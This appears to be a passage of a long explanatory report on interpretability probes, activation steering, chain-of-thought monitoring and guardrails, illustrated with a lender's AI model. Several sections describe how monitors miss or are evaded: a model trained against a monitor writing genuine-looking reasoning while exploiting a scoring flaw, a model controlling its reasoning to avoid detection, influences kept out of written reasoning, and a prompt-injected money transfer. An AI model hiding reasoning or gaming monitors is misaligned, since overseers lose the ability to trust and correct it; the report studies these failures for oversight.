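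Jia and Mu's GSM8K results do not support their conclusion that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning, so that a monitor can learn nothing from the text. In Kurtulush's tests, the same Llama model did far better on GSM8K when it wrote out the steps, so it needs them. It can still recover from one bad step because the question and the earlier steps remain in its input. A model that follows a false statement on a hard question may be unsure and defer to a confident claim. Much monitoring of chains of thought assumes that the model needs to write its reasoning down, but Jia and Mu's test measures only how easily an error in the text can mislead it. For the lender, the result means that a false line in a retrieved document may do the most harm in the hardest cases.

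The study also shows that a probe's measured accuracy can be misleading. When a language model read and labeled each response, a probe on Gemma's activations predicted with 75.0% accuracy whether Gemma would ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it. Accuracy was 99.9% with labels from a keyword search, but those labels partly reflected which kind of edit the researchers had made.

Jia and Mu then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering it along the directions the probes had found. Over 11,556 responses, steering along a single direction had almost no effect. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

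### Medical emergencies that a probe detects and the model misses

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether access to a model's internals can correct its mistakes in a high-stakes task. The study gave two models 400 patient messages and cases and checked whether their responses flagged the dangerous ones. Doctors had labelled 144 as hazards, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and 256 as harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) and 40 of the harmless cases (16%).

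Linear probes on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between this 98.2% and the model's 45.1% sensitivity as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model "knows" and what it does. But the two numbers measure different things, because AUROC describes how well the probe ranks cases, whereas sensitivity also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

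The gap is also smaller because the study used a keyword search to decide whether each response had recognised the hazard, and the search missed responses such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, so Qwen probably recognised around 40 of the 79 hazards that the study counts as missed.

The mix of cases also made the probe's task easier. A doctor wrote half of them for the study, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and only 6% of those were hazards. A classifier that only told invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

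But this can't explain the whole result. Even if all the probe's ranking errors involved pairs of invented cases, it would still have ranked about 93% of those pairs correctly. For pairs involving the 12 real hazards, the overall figure guarantees only that the probe ranked at least about 71% correctly. A hospital would need to test the probe on many more real messages before relying on it.

Basu and colleagues then tried four kinds of edit. They also used Steerling-8B, a model whose developers built in a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down. The table shows the main results, including two controls with random edits. A useful edit would correct many missed hazards and lose few hazards that the model had already caught.

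| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard features fixed at their average in caught cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
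| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling edits did no better than random ones. The version that corrected 17 hazards did so by switching hazard concepts off, which makes little sense if the model used those concepts to recognise danger. Before editing, 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01, so the layer contributed very little to the output.

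The features in Qwen came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but fixing the values of the top 20 changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That may be part of the reason, but single-layer edits in their patching and steering tests did change answers. They trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, so the features may also have been poor.

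Patching and steering pushed Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. The best setting caught a net 15 more hazards, raising sensitivity from 45% to about 56%. But Basu and colleagues derived the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which should have made the result look better. At strength 5, steering clearly beat a random direction, but they ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. The comparison also covers only hazards, so it does not show how many harmless messages the edit would turn into false alarms.

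Because many of the "missed" hazards came from the keyword search, some corrections may also have been changes in wording. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these edits are not ready for clinical use, but weaker evidence for its broader claim that editing a running model has fundamental limits.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an alarm instead. It would run alongside the model without changing its answer, and send suspicious cases to a clinician, who would make any correction. This requires only correlation, which a probe can establish.

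### An edit that reduced bias in hiring

Activation edits have worked better against discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work, with a gap in interview rates close to zero.

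The gap returned when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. Adding text from Meta's careers page raised Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from the company text.

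The gap under the Meta description disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender.

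They then edited the activations of four open models. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they calculated the average activations for each group and took the difference as the direction u, scaled to length 1. They set a neutral value b halfway between the two groups' positions along u. While the model was reading a résumé, they replaced each list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

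Suppose the average position along the race direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is 2. A résumé at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.7. Later layers then receive the same value along that direction for both résumés, while everything at right angles to it stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and every token.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni group, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown. Karvonen and Marks had built the direction from explicit signals such as names, so it seems to capture something more general than those signals, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

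Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where a model had shown little bias, its overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The test covered only two racial groups and two genders, and all the résumés came from information technology. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half the bias and did not transfer well between prompts. An employer would therefore have to repeat the counterfactual test on its own prompts and jobs.

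The hiring task was easier than the clinical ones. The hiring edit only had to stop the model from using a piece of information, and any decision counted as a success if it was the same for both versions of a résumé. The clinical edits had to make the model act on information it had overlooked, and only in the right cases. The Qwen edits also changed only one layer, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which may have helped. Their result does not show whether the edited models chose good candidates. The small change in acceptance rates is important because a model that rejected everyone would also have no gap.

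### Whether high-stakes use should require internal access

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that internal transparency is "a basic requirement". They write that training a model to give better outputs leaves its internal logic untouched and may leave unsafe processes in place. They want developers to design models from the start with separable components, and with records that let an auditor trace a decision to the part of the model that produced it. A regulator could then confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law.

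The experiments above give this position some support. Reading Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning would not have revealed the bias in its hiring decisions, although a counterfactual test did reveal it without looking inside the model. In the open models, internal access provided a way to reduce the bias that worked better than instructions.

Sengupta and colleagues ask for more than present tools can provide. They acknowledge that the methods need a lot of computing power and expert labour, that several different explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that a convincing explanation of a model's internals can fail under scrutiny. Anthropic, which develops language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Barez, Wu and colleagues survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and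 find it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that other safety measures handle poorly.

Basu and colleagues seem right to conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that it does because it reveals something about the model. A tool that passed such a test would be useful even if much of the model remained unexplained.

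Most deployers cannot inspect or edit their models' internals, because they use the models through a provider. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could apply their edit only to the open models. The lender could ask its provider to run a probe, but could not check the result itself.

Deployers that run open models themselves have more options, and these need not take much computing power. Jia and Mu ran their experiments on a single graphics processor. Good labels are harder to obtain, since the clinical probe needed 400 cases that doctors had assessed. Probes and edits are specific to one model's weights, so a deployer that switched models would have to build and test them again. Attribution graphs take much more expert effort, and few banks or hospitals could use them routinely.

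### Using a simpler model instead

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models rather than opaque models that are explained afterward. A person can directly follow the calculation of an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points system.

The lender could use a scorecard. Suppose every applicant starts with 100 points, loses 1.5 for each percentage point of debt payments above 20% of income, and loses 15 for each missed payment in the past year. The lender approves anyone with at least 60. The applicant with a debt share of 38% and one missed payment scores

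100 − 1.5 × 18 − 15 = 58

and the lender declines the loan. The letter can say that the missed payment cost her 15 points and that she would have passed without it. She would also have passed with a debt share of 36%. These reasons are faithful because they are the calculation, and the lender needs no probe to confirm them.

A scorecard can still be unfair, for instance if missed payments predict risk poorly for some groups, but the lender can see and change every rule. A scorecard may also be less accurate than a more complex model. The lender should measure that difference on its own past loans before choosing an opaque model for its accuracy.

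Points systems do not suit every task. No short list of rules can handle the many ways patients describe symptoms, which is one reason hospitals use language models. Some researchers are trying to make language models easier to interpret, for example by training them with most of their weights set to zero. Barez and colleagues report that such models are currently less capable and would have to be impractically large to match an ordinary model. A layer of named concepts is also of little use when most of the computation bypasses it, as in Steerling-8B.

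In lending, a language model can extract the figures from the documents and a scorecard can make the decision. The language model may still misread a bank statement, but the applicant can dispute a wrong figure.

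## Reading the chain of thought to catch problems

A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the answer, so it is a poor basis for telling an applicant why the lender refused her. But monitoring for problems requires only enough evidence in the text to flag the right cases, not a full explanation.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks, not as a story about how it reached its answer. METR tested this by giving three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a line stating the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve.

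Of 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its working on the clue nor mentioned it. Models did not always acknowledge using a clue, but their working usually revealed it. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model falsely claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, but it then adds 7 and answers 23, which shows that it used the clue.

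METR then gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so simple that the models needed no written steps to use them, even though the models often didn't mention those clues.

These are strong results on a rather favourable task. The runs without a clue used problems that the models could solve, so o3 could do well just by checking whether the reasoning contained a real solution. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. Monitoring would be harder in the lender's case. A debt share of 38% gives the assistant a plausible reason to refuse, so its reasoning would look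 complete whether or not the applicant's postcode affected the decision.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often confuse. Reasoning visibility means an observer can see some form of the reasoning. Mechanistic faithfulness means a written step reflects the computation behind the answer. Mechanistic localizability means researchers can find a compact part of that computation, such as one direction in the activations, and change the behaviour predictably by editing it. Behavioural monitorability means a particular monitor detects a particular behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

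Li and colleagues studied a DeepSeek model as it analysed computer code for security flaws. When they removed a direction in its activations linked to identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step identifying a flaw reflected something the model used to reach its verdict.

A jury of three OpenAI models did badly at monitoring the same analyses. It was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three tested models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one claim about a memory error that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

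In another study, a monitor correctly identified whether a hint from an authority had changed the model's answer. But seven analyses of the model's activations failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the study did not show that reading the reasoning added anything. A lender that tests a monitor should also compare it with a version that isn't given the chain of thought.

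In the security study, the jury graded technical work, which is harder than noticing that a chain of thought mentions an applicant's religion. The study is good evidence that a monitor can misjudge a chain of thought even when it is readable, but we can learn little from it about how often monitors miss simpler problems.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Many providers, including OpenAI, show deployers only a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, and may omit hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor would need in order to judge how firmly the text supports the answer. They did not measure these effects because they worked only with models whose raw reasoning and activations they could see.

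Most research on monitoring tests monitors that read raw reasoning, so the lender can't use those scores to predict how well its own monitor will do with summaries. The lender can measure that itself by planting known problems in test applications and counting how many the monitor catches.

Showing deployers the raw text would also have drawbacks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, notes that users could then spot and report problems. But developers might come under pressure to avoid embarrassment by training the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less informative. The paper makes no recommendation either way.

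### When the model has to write its steps

The main argument for expecting a chain of thought to contain useful evidence is that models cannot do some tasks without one. Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and others at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues explained the reasoning behind it.

A language model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in a single forward pass, so it must use the text it generates to complete a longer series. Models learn language from human writing, so by default they use words with their ordinary meanings, and people can read the steps. If serious misconduct takes a lot of planning, as a fraud spread over many transactions would, some of that planning should appear in the chain of thought.

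The model's design implies only that long reasoning must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues write that this text is readable in current models but might not remain so. They also say it is an open question whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, and that a model could write harmless steps while the incriminating part of its reasoning stays in its activations.

Models also write down reasoning when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and give the example of a model writing that it is transferring money because a website told it to. A monitor reading that could catch the prompt injection. However, the tendency could weaken with further training, so a chain of thought that shows no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

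*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons, Jenner and their co-authors used the argument to explain earlier failures. In hint tests, for example, the model could usually pick the suggested option without writing anything, so its chain of thought could be justifying an answer it already had. On this view, monitoring should become reliable once the model needs the chain of thought to reach its answer.

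Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show why this does not follow. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property of the output that a monitor has to predict. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the chain reveals about that property to someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the chain reveals nothing. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain as well as the prompt. Then

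0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The information that the chain carries about the whole output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If a task requires a chain of thought, the left-hand side is above zero, but all of that information may belong to the last term, which has nothing to do with the property. Suppose the lender wants to catch letters that disclose its internal credit score. The assistant may need its chain of thought to decide whether to approve the loan, and the chain may predict that decision perfectly without indicating whether the letter will mention the score.

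A monitor can miss a problem even when the chain contains the information needed to catch it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. An information gap means the monitor can't correctly infer from the chain what the model will do. An elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the output even with full access to it, perhaps because the rule is ambiguous. They expect elicitation errors to cause most failures with current models. The security jury's mistakes seem to be elicitation errors, since it had both the output and the reference answer.

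### How researchers score monitorability

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose an easy-to-run measure that scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, whether the user could follow the reasoning, and on coverage, whether it contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded chains from five reasoning models. The study used only correct answers to hard questions, so that the reasoning was probably necessary and successful. As percentages, the models' average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

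These scores show that the models still reason in readable language and rarely skip large parts of the working, but the written steps may not include everything that influenced the answer. A chain that went from a 38% debt share to a refusal could score full marks for coverage even if the postcode had been the deciding factor, because a reader could reach the same conclusion from the debt share alone. The team at Google DeepMind says the scores measure default behaviour, and that developers should combine them with tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

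Melody Guan and others at OpenAI published a broader set of tests in December 2025, covering three kinds of property a monitor might have to predict. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes the intervention tests, which are counterfactual tests that also check whether a monitor can infer the effect from the model's output. Other tests cover the process, such as whether a model applied a certain theorem, or the outcome, such as whether its code cheats. The score combines how often a monitor detects the property with how often it correctly reports that the property is absent, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

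According to the same paper, Guan and her colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But length is not the only factor. In the paper's comparison of Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a related model that writes text in blocks, the two were about equally monitorable, although DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test. A lender that lets its assistant reason at greater length may make it easier to monitor, but would have to test whether it does.

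### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

Bürger and colleagues argue that asking only whether a chain of thought is necessary is too crude, because a model may need the chain for one part of a task but not for the factor the monitor is looking for. They define four levels and illustrate them with a medical diagnosis in which the monitor must detect the influence of the patient's age.

| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
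|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the disease immediately |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the monitored factor | Age subtly biases the written working, so the model can't add its effect separately |
| 3 | Processing that factor over many consecutive forward passes | The model has to work on the question of age at length |

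To measure monitorability, they compare a model's answers with and without one fact in the prompt. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the model, using a chain of thought, gives the correct diagnosis when the fact is present, and p₀₁ the probability when it is absent. Then

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

R is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. The bound holds if, when the fact is present, the model would reach the diagnosis without its help no more often than it did when the fact was absent. The true share can be higher because the model may also use the fact in cases it would have got right anyway.

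The next step is to measure the articulation rate π, the share of correct answers in which the chain of thought uses the fact in its reasoning and doesn't just repeat it from the prompt. The monitorability score is

M = π / R, capped at 1

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 600 of 1,000 runs when the prompt includes her sex, and in 450 of 1,000 when it does not. Then p₁₁ is 0.60, p₀₁ is 0.45 and R is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so her sex influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct answers. If the chain of thought uses her sex in only 12 of those 600 answers (2%), the score is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. Readers of the chains would learn of the influence in at most 8% of the correct answers it affected.

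A score below 1 is a failure. For a failure at level 1, Bürger and colleagues also require the model to have less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought. This rules out the explanation that the model already had its answer and wrote a justification for it.

In their main test, Qwen3-8B chose between 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains per version. Among correct answers that required a chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. In a second diagnosis task with 48 possible diseases, the chains also rarely mentioned sex or age.

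The 19% and 24% are averages over selected cases, not all patients. The researchers scored a case only if removing the fact lowered the chance of a correct answer by more than 8 percentage points, because smaller effects are hard to measure and may not be important enough to mention. Careless judging does not explain the low scores. A language model decided whether each chain used a fact, and it agreed with human labels at least 93% of the time.

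Bürger and colleagues also checked whether these failures reach level 2. They took chains written without the fact, found the point where the model had settled on its answer, and inserted the fact into the prompt while keeping the chain's activations unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect on the answer for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through writing the chain, even though the text did not reveal this influence.

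One possible reason is that normal laboratory values differ between men and women. A model might apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might, and this would not make the diagnosis worse. Alternatively, the patient's sex may slightly bias many steps, or the model may reason about it in its activations without writing anything down. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

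The method can't identify which individual answers a fact influenced. It would also give a perfect score of 1 to a model that claims every fact was important. The four tested models had at most 31 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

Even so, the result helps explain why studies of monitoring disagree. Emmons, Jenner and their co-authors found almost perfect monitorability, but Bürger and colleagues think those experiments were very likely at level 3, where the model has to work at length on whatever is being monitored. They expect monitoring to become reliable at that level if the required work is long enough, but have not tested this. If they are right, a monitor should be better at catching an agent that plans a complicated fraud than an assistant that leans slightly against certain applicants. Discrimination in lending or hiring seldom requires planning, which fits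 with Karvonen and Marks's finding that Claude's reasoning about résumés did not mention race or gender.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

A loan officer who reads the assistant's reasoning has to decide which sentences to check. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which steps changed the outcome. They cut chains of thought for maths problems after each step and had the model continue 50 times from there. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

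A = Q − V

where V is the probability of reaching the original final answer before the step, and Q is the probability after it. A step counts as consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using almost the same words each time. One check changed nothing. The other led the model to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

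In the main test, which used a small Qwen model without built-in reasoning, fewer than 2% of steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best model did better than chance, but its score was about one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training the readers on labelled examples helped, mostly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. In those chains, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum possible given the noise. In chains that ended in a correct answer, the figure was 8% to 16%, although about 72% was possible. Chains with wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

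The study did not test human readers, who might do better on a loan file than a language model does on maths. A step can also be logically necessary and still have no advantage, if the model would have written something equivalent anyway, so a low advantage does not prove that a step is irrelevant. But the lender's loan officer still has no good reason to assume that the sentence about the missed card payment was decisive just because it sounds decisive.

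### How training can make reasoning less informative

How developers train a model affects how easily its reasoning can be monitored. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways monitoring could become harder. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep a model's reasoning readable. Rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning may remove useful evidence, and new designs may let models do more of their reasoning without text.

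Training a model to satisfy a monitor is particularly risky. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems whose scoring had a flaw it could exploit, and also rewarded it when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its chain of thought. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the flaw. In that situation, fewer alarms mean the monitor has become less useful, not that the model behaves better. The researchers also found that reasoning can become less informative even without a reward for satisfying the monitor.

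The loss may be partly avoidable. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for chains of thought that carry more information about the output, the model exploited the flaw less and its reasoning became more open. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The training also improved monitoring of models they hadn't altered this way. A lender that fine-tunes its own model should still avoid using the monitor's verdicts as a reward, and should keep some test cases out of training.

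Monitorability can fall in commercial models too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to do so. The model's system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning does not seem to explain the drop.

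OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text. It still concludes that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on the chain of thought.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with software tools. Nothing in OpenAI's description of this monitoring suggests that it would detect a lender's assistant treating two postcodes differently, so the lender would still have to test for that itself.

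## Guardrails: filters, judges and action checks around the model

Most guardrails check a model's inputs, outputs or actions, not its reasoning. They differ mainly in how precisely a developer can define what to block. A programmer can write a rule against printing card numbers in a few lines of code, but enforcing a rule against misleading advice requires judging what the text means.

### Pattern and format rules

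The simplest guardrail compares text with a fixed pattern, so the same text always gets the same result. To keep card numbers out of its letters, the lender could search each draft for 16 digits in a row. Other reference numbers can be that long too, so it would also run the checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. A random 16-digit number passes the checksum one time in ten, so this step removes about 90% of the false matches without missing any real card numbers.

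Format rules work the same way. Code can confirm that the recommendation is "approve", "decline" or "refer", that the loan amount matches the application, and that the letter includes the required paragraph on how to complain.

These rules fail because they match characters rather than meaning. A search for digits misses a card number written out in words. If the lender bans the word "guarantee" to prevent promises of approval, the rule blocks a harmless letter about a loan guarantee but allows "your application is certain to succeed".

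### Trained classifiers

Developers train classifiers to detect content that pattern matching cannot capture, such as threats or requests for illegal help. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people write a policy and label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under it. The classifier learns from the labels to score new text, but it never receives the policy. It runs quickly and takes little compute. However, changing the policy requires retraining, and the scores can be unreliable for text unlike the training examples.

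Several open guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models with extra training to detect prohibited content. Their prompts list the prohibited categories, and a deployer can edit that list.

### Setting the threshold

The deployer sets a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more prohibited texts but also flags more acceptable ones.

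Suppose a filter checks 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1%, or 100, are prohibited. At the chosen threshold it has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 prohibited outputs and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 acceptable outputs, which is 999. The share of its flags that are right, called precision, is

95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087

or about 9%. The table compares this with two other thresholds that the same filter might offer.

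| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more prohibited outputs and adds 3,996 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one is worthwhile if the ratio is above 60. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm does little harm if a clerk spends two minutes checking a letter, but it could do a lot if it leaves a patient without an answer.

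Some developers first decide how many false alarms they will accept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, compares how many attacks get through each filter when it is set to refuse 0.1% of a large collection of chatbot conversations.

### Scores on general tests

Most published comparisons report a score called F1, which is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high:

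F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on ten public tests, five using prompts and five using responses. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for five open models.

| Guardrail | Average, prompts | Average, responses | Lowest of ten | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.0 | 65.0 | 44.4 | 98.9 |
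| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 55.7 | 47.0 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.7 | 78.0 | 64.2 | 98.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 80.8 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 94.3 |
| ConsisGuard 7B | 81.6 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 95.8 |

Wang and colleagues' own model, ConsisGuard, leads GuardReasoner by less than one point. That lead is too small to matter, because GuardReasoner's scores differ by more than that between studies. It scored 78.8% on the ToxicChat test in this comparison but 74.8% on a version of the same test in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026).

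The variation in scores across tests matters more to a deployer. Llama Guard 3 was nearly perfect on one set of prompts but scored 44.4% on one set of responses. Each test defines "unsafe" differently, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a guardrail will apply a lender's definition well.

F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe cases in a test. The filter in the worked example would have an F1 of 97% on a test in which half the texts were prohibited, but 16% on the 100,000 outputs, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

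### Guardrails in finance

Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four open guardrails for Bloomberg, the financial data company. They first listed risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, including investment advice, disclosure of confidential information and suggestions that could amount to market manipulation. General safety lists leave most of these out. An ordinary filter would treat "Should I sell my shares in this company?" as harmless, but the law may restrict how a firm can answer it.

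People with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance then tried to make several financial question-answering systems break these rules. This produced 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. With their default settings, the guardrails caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs. They rarely raised false alarms, and none flagged more than 0.5% of 649 ordinary business questions written by experts.

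Gehrmann and colleagues next added the missing categories to each guardrail's prompt. The original Llama Guard's sensitivity on inputs fell from 7% to 2%. Llama Guard 3's rose from 22% to 23%, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. ShieldGemma's sensitivity improved most, from 10% to 35%, but it then flagged 32.8% of the ordinary business questions, or about 213 of the 649. They suggest that the guardrails' training on their original categories limits the effect of a new prompt.

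Some of the low scores are unsurprising, because these guardrails were not designed to recognise investment advice. But they also did badly on topics they are supposed to cover, such as violence, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3's F1 on these topics was 0.34, compared with the 0.94 its developers reported on their own test.

The inputs came from people trying to cause trouble, so the guardrails might do better or worse with ordinary customers. The models are also older than those in use now, and the study leaves out consumer credit. Still, the lender has good reason to doubt that adding lending rules to a general guardrail's prompt will make it enforce them.

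Commercial services vary just as much. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails against the policies of particular organisations. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 0.3% of violations of one US university's policy, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 59.5%, and LLM Guard caught 77.5%. Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged 4.6% of acceptable texts, and LLM Guard 6.7%. LLM Guard's F1 score was 43.2% on another education organisation's policy, about half its score on the university's.

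### Guardrails in medicine

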